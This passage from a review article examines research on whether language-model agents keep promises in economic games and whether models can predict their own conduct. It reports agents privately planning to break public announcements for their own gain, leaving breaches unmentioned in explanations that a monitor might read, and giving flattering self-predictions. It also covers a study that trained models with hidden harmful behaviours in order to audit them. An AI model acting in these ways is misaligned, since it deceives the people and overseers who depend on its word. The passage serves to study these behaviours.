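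- *Volunteer's Dilemma*: a volunteer gets nothing. The others get $1 each if someone volunteers and lose $5 each if nobody does.
- *Tragedy of the Commons*: each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player.
- *Public Goods*: each player puts up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- *Weakest Link*: each player chooses an effort from zero to five. Effort is costly, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

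The model received a prompt containing what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and then made its actual choice. On average, the models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

However, the models hadn't made these announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned every possible announcement in turn so that all models would face the same situations. The study therefore doesn't test whether models keep their own commitments. Its result may not carry over to those, because Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something didn't have the same effect as the model actually writing it.

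The 56.6% also needs a baseline. Consider a model that ignores its announcement completely. In the three games with two options, its choice would differ from the assigned one half of the time. In the three games with six options, it would differ five times out of six. The average is

(50% + 83.3%) / 2 = 66.7%.

The models kept the assigned promises about 10 percentage points more often than they would have by coincidence. GPT-5-mini "broke" exactly 66.7% of its promises, and its rate in every game matched that of a model that ignores its announcement. The small model Qwen3-30B broke only 29.4% of its promises, and in Public Goods it always contributed what the prompt said it had announced. In El Farol with three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in every scenario, even when that lost it money.

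Many of these departures also harmed nobody. Suppose a model and two other players share a lake with a limit of nine fish. The model has announced that it will catch two, and the others four each. If everyone keeps their word, they catch ten and all get nothing, but if the model catches only one fish, the lake survives. The models departed from their announcements in 72.9% of cases where doing so could benefit them without hurting the group, and in 38.4% of cases where it could benefit them at the group's expense.

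Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. About half never mentioned the announcement, another 34% mentioned it without calling the choice a breach or discussing its strategic value, and 16% did at least one of these. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its breaches, and the larger Qwen3-235B did so in 19%. In one case, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching no fish would honour its commitment and was the best choice, then caught five. A monitor that searches explanations for talk of deceit would miss most of these breaches, though it isn't clear that breaking an assigned promise involves deceit.

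### Promises that models made themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, let the models choose what to announce. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each reading the earlier ones. Finally, each agent read all the announcements and its own plan, and privately chose an action. The experiment covered about 126,000 agent-rounds with three models.

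The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches that the agent's private plan had already described.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
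| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In Weakest Link, a player earns more by keeping their word if the others keep theirs. When everyone gives full effort, each player earns $5, and a player who drops to an effort of four earns only $4. Claude's agents never broke an announcement in this game and earned $5 in every round. GPT-5.2's agents had the same incentive, but they broke 15.3% of their announcements and earned only $0.62 on average.

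The agents had privately planned about four-fifths of all the breaches. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. It often planned and announced that it would volunteer, then changed its choice after reading the other announcements. Anyone who hears another player volunteer can gain $1 by not volunteering, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody volunteers and all lose $5. GPT-5.2's agents lost $0.73 a round on average. Fewer than half of the breaches were planned in this case and in three others in the table.

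When an agent's announcement differed from its private plan, it broke the announcement about nine times out of ten. The plan is evidently a better predictor of what an agent will do than the announcement. But Shi and colleagues didn't test agents without a plan, so the plan may not have caused the breach. Unlike Charness and Dufwenberg, they also had no group that played without making announcements, so their results don't show how much an announcement changes what a model does.

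The instructions may have encouraged the models to say one thing and do another. The instructions told each agent to maximise its outcome and, in the planning step, to state separately what it would do and what it would say. Participants in the human experiments had no such instructions, so the studies don't show that models are less trustworthy than people.

### One round of the Diner's Dilemma

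An expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and adds $8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives $5 and adds $2. Each of the five diners pays a fifth of the bill. If all order cheap dishes, the bill is $10 and each comes out $3 ahead:

5 − 10/5 = 3.

If one of them switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises by $6, of which he pays $1.20. The meal is worth $5 more to him, so he gains $3.80, while each of the others pays $1.20 more. His gain is the same whatever the others order, so a diner who cares only about his own payoff always orders the expensive dish.

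| Orders | Each expensive diner gets | Each cheap diner gets |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | – | $3.00 |
| One expensive, four cheap | $6.80 | $1.80 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | $3.20 | −$1.80 |
| All expensive | $2.00 | – |

In a typical first round, the GPT-5.2 agents all said they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. Each had planned to take advantage of the others, and each earned $2 instead of $3.

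Llama's agents broke almost exactly as many announcements and earned $2.99. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Each agent gave up $3.80 by doing this and gained nothing from the announcement, but every other diner was better off than if the agent had kept its word. Llama's agents did much the same in El Farol, announcing that they would go out and then staying at home. A breach rate is therefore little guide to harm unless one also knows what the agents did instead.

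Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. Their earnings stayed at about $2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish, but after the first round they mostly announced that they would. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's and Claude's agents at first broke nearly every announcement, but by the end they broke only 5% and 8%, respectively. By then, GPT-5.2's agents were openly contributing almost nothing, while Claude's contributed enough to raise their earnings from 5 tokens to about 6, out of a possible 7.5.

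### Mixing different models

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents running one model in a group of agents running another. The table gives average earnings in the Diner's Dilemma when the minority agent announced first.

| Odd one out | Other four | Odd one out earned | Each of the others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | $4.15 | $2.60 |
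| Claude | Llama | $5.99 | $1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

A single Llama agent grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents or four Claude agents lost out to them from the first round on. Letting it announce last, after reading the others' announcements, made its losses worse. The figures are consistent with the other four always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

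Shi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the agents interpreted announcements. In their account, Llama's agents acted as though "I'll order cheap" were binding and ordered cheaply too, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated it as non-binding. If so, in a group of agents from different developers, some could consistently win and others consistently lose, even if no developer intended it.

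The paper's own data support this explanation only weakly. Llama's orders matched the other agents' announcements just 52% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 55% with Claude, hardly better than a coin toss. In groups made up only of Llama agents, they ordered cheap dishes while announcing expensive ones, so they clearly weren't following each other's announcements there. Llama may simply order the cheap dish more often than the other models do, which would cost it money when the rest of the group never orders it.

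Llama does not always lose, either. Two Llamas grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $4.38 each, $2.85 more than the others. Grouped with three Claudes, two Llamas again did far worse. This variation makes it hard to predict a mixed group's behavior from how each model behaves alone, which supports the researchers' advice to test the actual combination before using it.

Large differences in earnings don't always mean that one side exploited the other. In El Farol, a lone Claude earned $7.40 a round while the four Llamas earned almost nothing. But the Llamas had stayed home, so Claude didn't reduce their earnings by going out.

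### Reputation and penalties

The ten-round games included a mild form of reputation. After each round, every agent saw who had kept their word and rated the others from 1 (certain to break it) to 5 (reliable). The ratings appeared in the agents' instructions for the next round. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents gave each other an average rating of 1.2 and kept acting against their announcements. A bad rating did them little harm, since they were all already ordering the expensive dish.

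When one Claude played with four GPT-5.2 agents, the trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but earnings didn't change. The agents trusted each other's words more only because they had begun to announce their selfish, expensive orders truthfully.

A penalty for breaking promises would probably have a similar limitation, because it would give people a reason to keep a promise but no reason to make one. If diners had to pay more than $3.80 for ordering something other than what they announced, a promise to order the cheap dish would become credible. But anyone could avoid the fine by announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, so self-interested diners would still end up with $2 each. Shi and colleagues propose testing penalties on language models as a next step.

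Repeated play may also help less when partners change. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark by Tewolde and co-workers, who found that the cooperation that models develop through repeated play deteriorates as their partners vary. The benchmark measured cooperation, though, not whether agents did what they said they would.

### Apologies and what follows them

An apology often includes a promise to act differently next time. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four newer models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other player gets a penalty of 10.

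The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message. Each then read the other's decision and any message before choosing again. The table shows what happened when one copy had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologised.

| Model | Apologising agent then cooperated | Its partner then cooperated |
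|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini were likely to cooperate when they apologised, but their partners often defected anyway. Claude cooperated in only 41% of cases when it didn't apologise, so knowing whether it had apologised helped considerably in predicting whether it would cooperate. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49% of cases) than when it didn't (94%). The agents chose whether to apologise, so these results don't show that apologising changed what they did.

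Mistral also apologised almost every time its partner had taken advantage of it, even though it had nothing to apologise for. In the 30 such cases where the agents knew only about the latest round, both apologised and then defected.

Some broken promises looked more like confusion than bad faith. In one exchange, a Claude agent proposed that both players settle into cooperation by choosing Option A, which was the option to defect, and both then chose it. An observer who read only the word "cooperate" would count this as a broken promise, but the agents had done what they agreed to do.

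In a second experiment, an agent could back up its apology by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 cases after exploiting its partner, and both agents then cooperated every time. The compensation may have persuaded partners who would have doubted an apology alone, but there was only one case without it to compare. With Claude, both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 cases with compensation and 9 of 16 without it. Mistral always compensated its partner, but the partner cooperated in only 1 of 30 cases.

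The payments also had limited consequences. They changed the penalties that the agents saw before their next choice, but the experiment ended after that choice and the points had no further use.

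## Can a language model say in advance what it will do?

When the agents in these games acted, their own announcements and apologies were in the context window. A self-prediction normally isn't in the context window when the model acts, because the model made it in a separate conversation. For example, a developer might ask a model how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user insisted it was wrong, and later put it in that situation in a new conversation. The model then has no record of its prediction, so the prediction is only a forecast and can't change what the model does.

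People can remember their predictions and partly follow them, as Sherman's participants did, but a researcher can ask a model to predict its behaviour without changing that behaviour.

### Comparing predictions with behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. Eight concerned conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking an airline's rules to please a customer, and the ninth measured accuracy on exam questions. The study had twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, and two entries each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning on and one with it off.

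One evaluation tested how easily models give in to pressure on multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted on a different option, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave up its correct answer in each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not show where it would give in more often. When it saw the questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rates of the other models predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.37.

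The table gives correlations averaged over all models and evaluations. A prediction that was the same for every situation counted as 0.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
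| Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same items (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

Models made better predictions when given more information, but not when asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. If they had private knowledge of their own tendencies, their answers about themselves should have been better. With the exact items, those answers were slightly worse (0.24 against 0.28), a difference that could be due to chance.

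The 0.35 figure makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because averaging the answers of about ten models cancels out much of the random error that a single model's answer still contains. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, checking each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

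A model can know something particular about itself only if it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own as

share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that random error in the measurements would allow. For exam accuracy the share was about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard, so poor self-knowledge there means little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 0.97. There was a lot for a model to know in that case, yet direct self-report reached only 0.01, and predictions based on the opening of each task reached 0.11. Those two figures are rough, because there were only seven situations and a long exchange with a customer is hard to predict from its opening.

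Models' predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly (0.12) with the part of their behaviour that other models' average behaviour didn't explain, mostly because of the tests of discrimination and giving in to pressure. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or skill at reading the items that the other models' average didn't capture. Larger models didn't do detectably better at direct self-report, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

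### Flattering answers

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate is bad, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general when given a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

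Models' more flattering predictions about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. One evaluation offered models a higher score for an exam answer they believed was wrong. Their predictions from a description were on average 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. For tool misuse, both predictions were too low, by 42 points for themselves and 35 for agents in general.

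Part of the difference arises because the two questions elicit different kinds of answer. In a test with the six smaller models, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72% to 49% when only the subject of the final question was changed, from "you" to AI agents in general. Models asked about themselves tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", while models asked about a typical assistant estimated a frequency. In Anscombe's terms, the first kind of answer looks more like an expression of intention than a prediction, but the model won't have that answer in its context window when it acts.

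Models were less likely to predict their own misconduct when the question described it more plainly. For the exam with misleading points, one Gemini model's average prediction of its own misconduct fell from 75% to 0% when the question spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, then tested how well the models could predict their tendency to say yes. They measured this tendency by comparing how often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no".

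After the training, all four models were better at predicting their own tendency. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72. But the training also changed the tendency, so a model could learn its old record perfectly and still be wrong about what it does now.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's predictions about itself partly describe how it behaved before training. Their results for Qwen2.5-72B support this, since its predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). The opposite was true of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new. Training may have pulled Llama's behaviour towards what it had learned to say about itself, which would be a kind of binding effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

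The skill the models learned was also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict features of a single reply, such as the second word, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Its score for predicting how it behaves across many situations hardly improved, from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Claims of privileged self-knowledge

That last exercise followed 2024 work by Felix Binder and co-workers, who trained models to predict properties of their own replies. They took the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has access to information about itself that an outside observer can't get. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, make a similar claim about models without such training. They asked models to predict, without reasoning first, such things as a particular word of their reply or which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning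 about it. The models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and chance alone would produce an advantage that large only about 2% of the time.

This result passes one of Blandfort and Pawar's controls, the comparison with other models' predictions. But Naphade and colleagues didn't compare it with predictions about AI models in general. This omission matters because a model asked to predict any model's reply may start by working out its own. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this in preliminary data on exam questions. When models predicted how another named model would score, their answers fitted their own performance (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Such a model would predict itself well without any information about how it differs from others, though its forecasts of single replies could still be useful.

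Naphade and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 could partly anticipate the effect of its own reasoning. Its quick predictions of what it would choose after reasoning matched those later choices more closely than its quick choices did. However, they measured the match with KL divergence, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so GPT-5.2 could have scored better just by being less certain when asked for a prediction.

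Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might predict its next reply but not how often it gives in over hundreds of conversations. Its hidden state at the end of a prompt already contains information about the reply, and training can teach it to report that information. No single hidden state represents the rate. They haven't tested this explanation, but they propose using a linear probe to look for such rates inside a model.

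Models can describe some of their habits with help. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained seven versions of Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviours, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. For each version, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that kept the hidden states linked to the behaviour active while the model answered general questions about itself. With these adapters, all seven versions reported what they had learned to do. An earlier kind of adapter, trained once and applied to every model, failed completely on some versions, where it nearly always named a wrong behaviour.

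All the versions came from the same original model but had learned different things, so a general description of AI assistants couldn't have produced these reports. But making the adapter requires the data used to train the behaviour, and a person who read that data could often give the same answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports also revealed broader misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the data. Their method is a way to audit a model, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a user simply asks a model what it would do.

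*Don't Ask* (2026) gives a reason for caution about ordinary self-ratings. The researchers had a small Llama model rate itself on qualities such as focus, and steered its hidden states at different points. Steering during the conversation before the question barely changed most ratings, while steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the effect of steering throughout. The ratings therefore depended mostly on the model's state while it answered, and much less on its state during the conversation it was supposed to rate.

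Blandfort and Pawar also cite five studies from 2025 and 2026, one of them from the UK AI Security Institute, in which models' stated preferences or values did predict their behaviour in particular settings. They say these studies lack a baseline that predicts behaviour without input from the model being tested. The predictions may be accurate and useful even if they reflect only what AI assistants have in common. No one will know whether any of the five results shows self-knowledge until someone repeats the studies with questions about AI models in general.

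### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's stated values should also give some indication of what it will choose. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India. In a separate task, each model chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The choices contradicted the stated values in 14% to 19% of cases.

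Shen and colleagues call these gaps alarming, but a baseline makes them look smaller. The models agreed in roughly 70% to 80% of their responses. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks and the two answers were unrelated, they would conflict in

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%

of cases. The stated values therefore had clear predictive value, although common knowledge of which values people approve of could explain both answers.

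The researchers' main score, F1, also exaggerates the differences between models because it depends on the less common "disagree" answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.56, but their contradiction rates were similar, at 19% and 15%.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a weaker link between the values models report and the values their choices express. Ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, then chose between courses of action for people who had asked for advice on Reddit. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did the same tasks.

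The models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher. Another model's choices would therefore have predicted a model's own choices almost perfectly, while its own questionnaire answers predicted them poorly. Blandfort and Pawar found the same pattern. Because the models' choices were so similar, testing ten models gave Huang and colleagues little more evidence than testing one.

In May 2026, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen tested whether reasoning closes the gap by letting a model consider its values before it acts (*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*). They gave models requests for advice. Each model first rated whether its advice should encourage or discourage each of ten values. It then wrote a reply, either at once or after four steps of reasoning. Another model identified the values in the reply, and the researchers scored how well they matched the ratings. A perfect match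 would score 1, and random ratings scored about 0.30.

| Model | Replied at once | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning, then left them out of its advice. Good advice may not need to mention every value the adviser considered, so these omissions don't necessarily show that GPT-4o failed to act on its values. The models also weren't shown their earlier ratings when they wrote the reply, so they had no stated commitment in the context window to follow.

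Rakshit and colleagues then had a set of agents compare GPT-4o's replies with its ratings and rewrite the replies to fit. This raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577, while correcting only the reasoning had little effect. Some of the improvement must come from the system's design, which kept a rewrite only if it scored at least as well on essentially the same measure the researchers used for the final result. But people who compared the replies without knowing which were rewritten also judged the rewrites a better match for the stated values in 65% to 68% of comparisons, excluding ties. As with compulsory plans, outside software brought the model's behavior closer to what it had said.

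### Putting the prediction back into the window

To test whether a self-prediction binds a model's later action, a researcher would put the prediction in the model's context window before the model acts. Armstrong and Lehr and colleagues found that text already in the window can shift a model's later answers, but the shift isn't always towards agreement with that text, so the model wouldn't necessarily do what it had predicted.

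*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. Three models played people of different ages, backgrounds and personalities in the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner chooses how much to return. Before playing, each model predicted how traits such as age would affect the amount people sent.

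In one condition, the researchers put these predictions into the instructions for the game. Some models then played more in line with the predictions, but others did not. When the researchers inserted beliefs that differed from the model's own, its play tended to match them less well. Having a prediction in the context window therefore wasn't enough to control what the model did. These predictions were also about groups of people whom the model would imitate, so a statement about itself, such as "I would not give in", might work differently.

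A second experiment shows why such a test should compare a prompt with both filler text and no added text. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) added a prompt for commitment partway through an agent's task and compared it with filler of the same length. The commitment prompt reduced variation in the agents' behaviour by 28% relative to the filler. Relative to no added text, the reduction wasn't statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The filler may therefore have caused some of the 28% difference by making the agents' behaviour more variable. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the commitment prompt and the filler.

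No published experiment appears to have done the same with a model's prediction of its own behavior. A researcher could repeat the test of giving in to pressure, showing models their own prediction, a different prediction, filler text or nothing extra, and compare the results. Llama predicted, inaccurately, that it would never give in. If seeing that prediction made Llama give in less often, the error would shrink, as it did for Sherman's participants.
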